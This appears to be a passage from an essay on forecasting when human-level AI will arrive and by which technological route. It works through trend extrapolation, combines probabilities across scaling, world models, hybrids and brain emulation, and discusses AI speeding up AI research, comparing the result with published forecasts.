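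METR's own November update gives Naam some support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that exponential progress continued on some capabilities, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For example, when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index.

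### Eighteen months of forecasts

Most recent forecasters of AI have underestimated its progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckoned that a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take between six and 18.

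Todd had also extended existing trends in AI's abilities to the end of 2026, and those figures were too low as well. Extending a trend gives too low a forecast if the trend is speeding up. But these misses all concern one technology over one short period, so they are closer to a single surprise than to dozens. They don't show that the next forecasts will also be too low.

### When there is no trend to trust

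Trends are least useful when nobody can measure the capability, as with research judgement. They also help little when partial success doesn't count. An attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis with one gap fails, so before November 2026 there was no rising score to extend. A forecaster could have tracked AI's results on easier problems, but would have had to guess what score on them meant that AI could prove the hypothesis.

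Physical limits can end a trend even if it has been smooth so far. A solar panel that turns 22% of sunlight into electricity can double its efficiency at most twice, whatever the material. Trends also sometimes end because no successor arrives, even though physics allows one. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and airliners have flown slower since because few people would pay for the extra speed.

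### Reconciling the two forecasts

Suppose the capability that technologies A and B could deliver needs a fiftyfold improvement on some measure that doubles every two years. That is 5.6 doublings, so the trend reaches the threshold in early 2038. Allowing for past errors, the forecaster gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2040, compared with the 44% estimated from the two routes.

The forecaster first checks whether both figures describe the same event, since a laboratory record and an affordable product can be years apart. If they do, the forecaster looks for what each method left out. The trend includes contributions from technologies nobody has thought of, while the 44% covers only A and B. Adding the 17% chance for unlisted routes, estimated earlier from past surprises, raises the 44% to 54%.

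The trend forecast assumes that the pace will hold. Suppose today's technology is close to its limit, so another change of method is needed, and the pace held through three of the four previous changes. Laplace's rule gives a 4/6 chance that it will hold again. If it doesn't, the forecaster gives only a 20% chance of arrival by 2040. The trend forecast becomes

(2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 60%.

The gap between the two estimates has shrunk from 36 points to 6. Both are estimates of the same event, so the forecaster averages them with equal weights and gets 57%.

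The average is less reassuring if both figures are based on the same data. A's 30% depended partly on the falling weight of batteries. If the capability's measure also reflects battery weight, agreement between the methods is weak evidence that either is right.

The forecaster still has to decide where to add the extra three points in the forecast of the winning route. Assigning them all to unlisted routes raises their chance from 17% to about 23%. If the measure has been rising mainly because A is improving, raising A's chance makes more sense.

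## Applying the method to human-level AI

Experts disagree about when human-level AI will arrive and which technology will achieve it, and many base their answer to one question on their opinion about the other. Researchers who doubt language models tend to give later dates than those who trust them. The method treats the two questions separately.

### A definition without a method

A forecaster might define human-level AI like this:

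- **Result:** an AI system does the work that people do for pay at a computer.
- **Standard:** judges draw 1,000 tasks at random from all such occupations, some of them a month long, and find the system's work at least as good as a competent worker's on 95%.
- **Cost:** a task costs no more than the worker's pay for it.
- **Date:** the day a developer first has such a system, released or not.
- **Judge:** an independent panel that can test unreleased systems and may rule afterwards.

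The last two parts are the hardest to apply. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026, so outside inspection is possible. But the panel would need more access than METR, which did not have unrestricted access to the company's unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Other definitions could move the date by years. Sarma and colleagues list several, including AI that does most economically valuable work at human level and AI that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. As they point out, a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

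### The routes in late 2026

The leading route is further scaling of language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Scaling means using more computing power for both stages and making many small improvements along the way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms at least threefold. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly increase in effective computing.

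A second route keeps deep learning but changes how the network learns. For example, a network that kept learning from each job might overcome the weak long-term memory of today's models.

World models are a third candidate. A world model predicts how a situation will develop, so a system can try out actions in the model before taking them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed a design that learns from observation and predicts abstract features of what comes next instead of the next word.

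Hybrids with symbolic reasoning combine a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules. Systems that write proofs in Lean already do this.

The fifth route, brain emulation, is far behind. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each neuron behaves.

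| Route | What could stop it without stopping the others |
|---|---|
| Scaling language models | Developers run out of useful data and feedback |
| New methods within deep learning | Nobody finds one that still works at large scale |
| World models | Small errors in prediction ruin long plans |
| Hybrids with symbolic reasoning | Most work does not fit explicit rules |
| Brain emulation | Scans miss details that neurons depend on |

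World models could be listed under new methods, since LeCun's design is a deep neural network, but they deserve their own entry because the evidence about them differs. Hybrids raise the same problem as the Riemann proof, which is how to assign credit. Suitable yes-or-no questions would be whether the first successful system was trained mainly on text and whether it relied on a separate symbolic program.

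In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Artificial intelligence now covers four of the five routes in the table. The last three paths cannot deliver human-level AI, because they improve or connect human minds. Enhanced researchers might still speed up one of the other routes.

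Genewein and colleagues also describe four pathways to superintelligence, meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. These are scaling, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI. All four start from AI that has already reached human level, so a forecaster who copied them into the table would be assuming the event they were trying to predict. However, AI can start helping with AI research long before it reaches human level. This help could speed up any of the routes, so it belongs in the forecast as a common cause.

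### Who expects which route

Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion into three groups and divide the second in two.

| Group | View | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods will suffice, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Deep learning needs some targeted new ideas | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later |
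| Economic sceptics | Views on the technology vary, but the economy will change slowly | 2040s or later, for the economy |

They place Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the first group. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, as models that are good at coding and research help produce their successors. Supporters of this view argue that performance has improved predictably with computing power over many orders of magnitude, and that one method has produced competence in coding, medicine and mathematics together. They see no reason why the improvement should stop just short of human level.

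LeCun argues that models which predict text one piece at a time can never reach human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles used to test AI, has a different objection. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a system that does well only after enormous practice has shown little intelligence. He favours combining neural networks with a search through possible programs.

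The mathematical results of 2026 count against the strongest form of LeCun's argument, since a system with no ability to plan could hardly have found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They are much weaker evidence about work that cannot be checked automatically, and the best models still fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's real tasks. Chollet's objection matters less under a definition based on results, because a model trained on every common occupation would pass most of the test, however inefficient its training. The objection would still matter for the unusual tasks in the sample, which could decide whether a model meets a 95% standard.

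The table links each method to a date, but individual experts' forecasts do not always match it. LeCun, one of the best-known critics of the leading route, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though it could also take much longer. His estimate is earlier than the dates in the second row.

### What the AAAI survey implies about the date

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People often cite this as evidence that human-level AI is far away.

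The question covered only scaling and gave no deadline. Suppose scaling has a 20% chance of success by some date, and four other routes have independent chances of 15% each. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85⁴, or 58%. If scaling's chance were 60%, the total would be 79%. Doubts about scaling should therefore lower the overall forecast, but by much less than they lower the estimate for scaling.

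The answers also depend on what respondents meant by current approaches. Models trained to reason at length were only months old at the time of the survey. If someone reaches human-level AI in 2029 by adding one new technique for long-term memory to a language model, many of the 76% could fairly say they were right about current approaches.

For a deadline of two or three years, the survey is stronger evidence, because none of the other routes is close enough to succeed in that time if the leading one fails.

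### Chips, money and people

Every route to human-level AI needs large quantities of the same chips, though brain emulation would need them only once the scans existed. The routes also share investors, so research on all of them would slow down if those investors lost confidence. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were together spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in rule-based AI, received about $500 million over a decade.

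The routes also compete for these resources, and most of the money has gone to the leading route, partly because each company fears what would happen if a rival reached human-level AI first.

If language models stopped improving, investors who blamed the design would move their money to world models and hybrids, while those who decided that AI as a whole had been oversold would withdraw it, as they did in earlier slumps. A forecaster who expects the first reaction should assume weaker dependence between the routes than one who expects the second.

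### AI that speeds up research

The most important common cause may be AI itself. The best public evidence is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures. On Anthropic's own version of an Epoch AI index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

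METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 on the first estimate and 1.3 on the estimate that includes other developers. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

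Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than the models did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. (The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues give 3.2.)
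- Better algorithms take both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up needs nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts the range at four to nine.
- New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI was giving them a twelvefold boost. That fits, but such self-reports deserve caution. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but it is less clear whether people have become better at judging their own speed.

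OpenAI's evidence shows that AI agents help unevenly with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up with the same title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where the agents succeed. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, so they evidently still fail at many tasks shorter than the longest they can do. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models.

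All these measurements come from companies that build language models, so they show faster progress on the leading route. We can only infer whether the other routes gain as much. An agent that writes code and monitors experiments should be useful for any kind of neural network or hybrid, though it helps less in a laboratory that slices and scans brain tissue. But the leading companies use the strongest models internally before anyone else can get them, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. A small firm working on world models has only released models and fewer chips.

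The size of this difference affects which technology reaches human-level AI first more than it affects the date. Suppose language models need four more years at the old pace and world models need twelve. If AI doubles the pace of both, the waits become two and six years, and the gap shrinks from eight years to four. If AI doubles the pace of language models but speeds up world models by only a fifth, the waits become two and ten years, and the gap stays at eight.

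Some critics of current methods doubt that AI will help the other routes much. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that today's systems lack both general intelligence and the creativity to invent a system that has it. On that view, AI will speed up routine work on every route, but people will still have to come up with the decisive ideas.

### An illustrative forecast

A hypothetical forecaster at the end of 2026 considers two sets of conditions equally likely. In favourable conditions, AI keeps speeding up research on every route, and chips and money stay plentiful. In unfavourable conditions, the speed-up fades or the money runs out. The forecaster treats the routes as independent once the conditions are known. All figures in the table except those in the last row are assumptions made for the example.

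| Route | 2030, favourable | 2030, unfavourable | 2030, overall | 2040, favourable | 2040, unfavourable | 2040, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling language models | 55% | 15% | 35% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| New methods within deep learning | 18% | 2% | 10% | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| World models | 7.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 42% | 8% | 25% |
| Hybrids with symbolic reasoning | 7.5% | 0.5% | 4% | 34% | 6% | 20% |
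| Brain emulation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Unlisted routes | 2% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| At least one | 69% | 18% | 43% | 98% | 50% | 74% |

(Each date means the end of that year.)

If we ignore the common cause and apply the disjunctive rule to the overall figures, we get 47% by 2030 and 86% by 2040. Accounting for the common cause therefore lowers the 2030 estimate by 3 points and the 2040 estimate by 12. It matters little for 2030 because scaling alone contributes 35 of the 43 points. By 2040 several routes have a fair chance of succeeding, so the total depends heavily on whether they would fail together.

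The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 74% |
| Routes independent | 47% | 86% |
| Scaling half as likely to succeed | 30% | 66% |
| All other routes half as likely to succeed | 39% | 66% |
| Unlisted routes twice as likely to succeed | 44% | 75% |
| Favourable conditions 25% likely instead of 50% | 30% | 62% |

For 2030, the forecaster should spend most of their time on the chance that scaling works and the chance of favourable conditions. For 2040, the conditions and the assumption about dependence matter most. Halving and doubling are arbitrary changes, and a forecaster would vary an input less if they were surer of it. But no reasonable change to the estimate for brain emulation would visibly affect the forecast, and even doubling the share for unlisted routes adds only a percentage point, because so many other routes could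 succeed.

The common cause has a larger effect on the forecast if 2030 passes without human-level AI. The chance that conditions are favourable would then fall from 50% to 27%, and the chance of arrival by 2040 would fall from 74% to 54%. A forecaster who had assumed independence would still put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 73%.

### Why an early date favours the leading route

An early deadline doesn't give a route that is behind enough time to catch up. The route's developers still have to find a version that works, raise the money, train a large system and fix what goes wrong. In the illustrative forecast, the rival routes' combined prospects improve greatly between 2030 and 2040, while scaling's chance rises only from 35% to 55%.

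We can use the same figures to estimate which route will reach human-level AI first. Scaling succeeds in 35 of the 43 futures in which human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030, and in about 9 of those 35 another route does too. If scaling comes first in half of the 9, it comes first in about 71% of the 43. The same calculation for arrivals between 2031 and 2040 gives only about 37%. By then a forecaster would know that scaling had not worked quickly, and the other routes would have had time to catch up.

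A forecaster who expects world models to reach human-level AI by 2028 has to explain how they could overtake language models so fast. One possible explanation is that a language model invents the winning design. The simplest way to score that case is to credit the system that passes the test and record separately which tools its developers used.

### Comparison with a trend and with current forecasts

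There is no good trend for the whole capability. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that divides human cognition into ten areas, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in early 2029. That is earlier than the illustrative forecast's median, in the early 2030s, but two scores are weak evidence of a trend. The models' scores also varied widely across the ten areas, so the remaining progress may depend on a few weaknesses that are hard to fix.

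Published forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of Genewein's co-authors, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). By "Minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, which is a lower standard than competence in every occupation. The researcher Ege Erdil gave two forecasts the same month in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sarma and colleagues report the forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

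| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |

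Legg gives human-level AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the technologies competing with language models together have at most a 5% chance of reaching it by then, anyone who accepts Legg's forecast has to give language models at least a 60% chance, whether or not the technologies' chances are independent.

Erdil's two forecasts are closer to Legg's than the 2040 median suggests. Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. If that would also bring full automation by 2040, it accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points, and the chance of full automation by 2040 in the other 80% of futures is only 37.5%. Erdil appears to give some weight to a very fast world and more to a slow one, much as the hypothetical forecaster does with favourable and unfavourable conditions.

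The illustrative forecast falls between Legg's and Erdil's, but that isn't evidence for it, because anyone choosing such inputs today already knows their views and could be influenced by them.

Other current forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which is narrower than human-level AI. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a system could still fail at many other jobs, and how quickly it would learn them depends on whether research kept accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Even without further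 acceleration, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast. If Todd's date is right and the remaining work would have taken six years at the earlier pace, human-level AI would arrive between the end of 2029 and the end of 2030.
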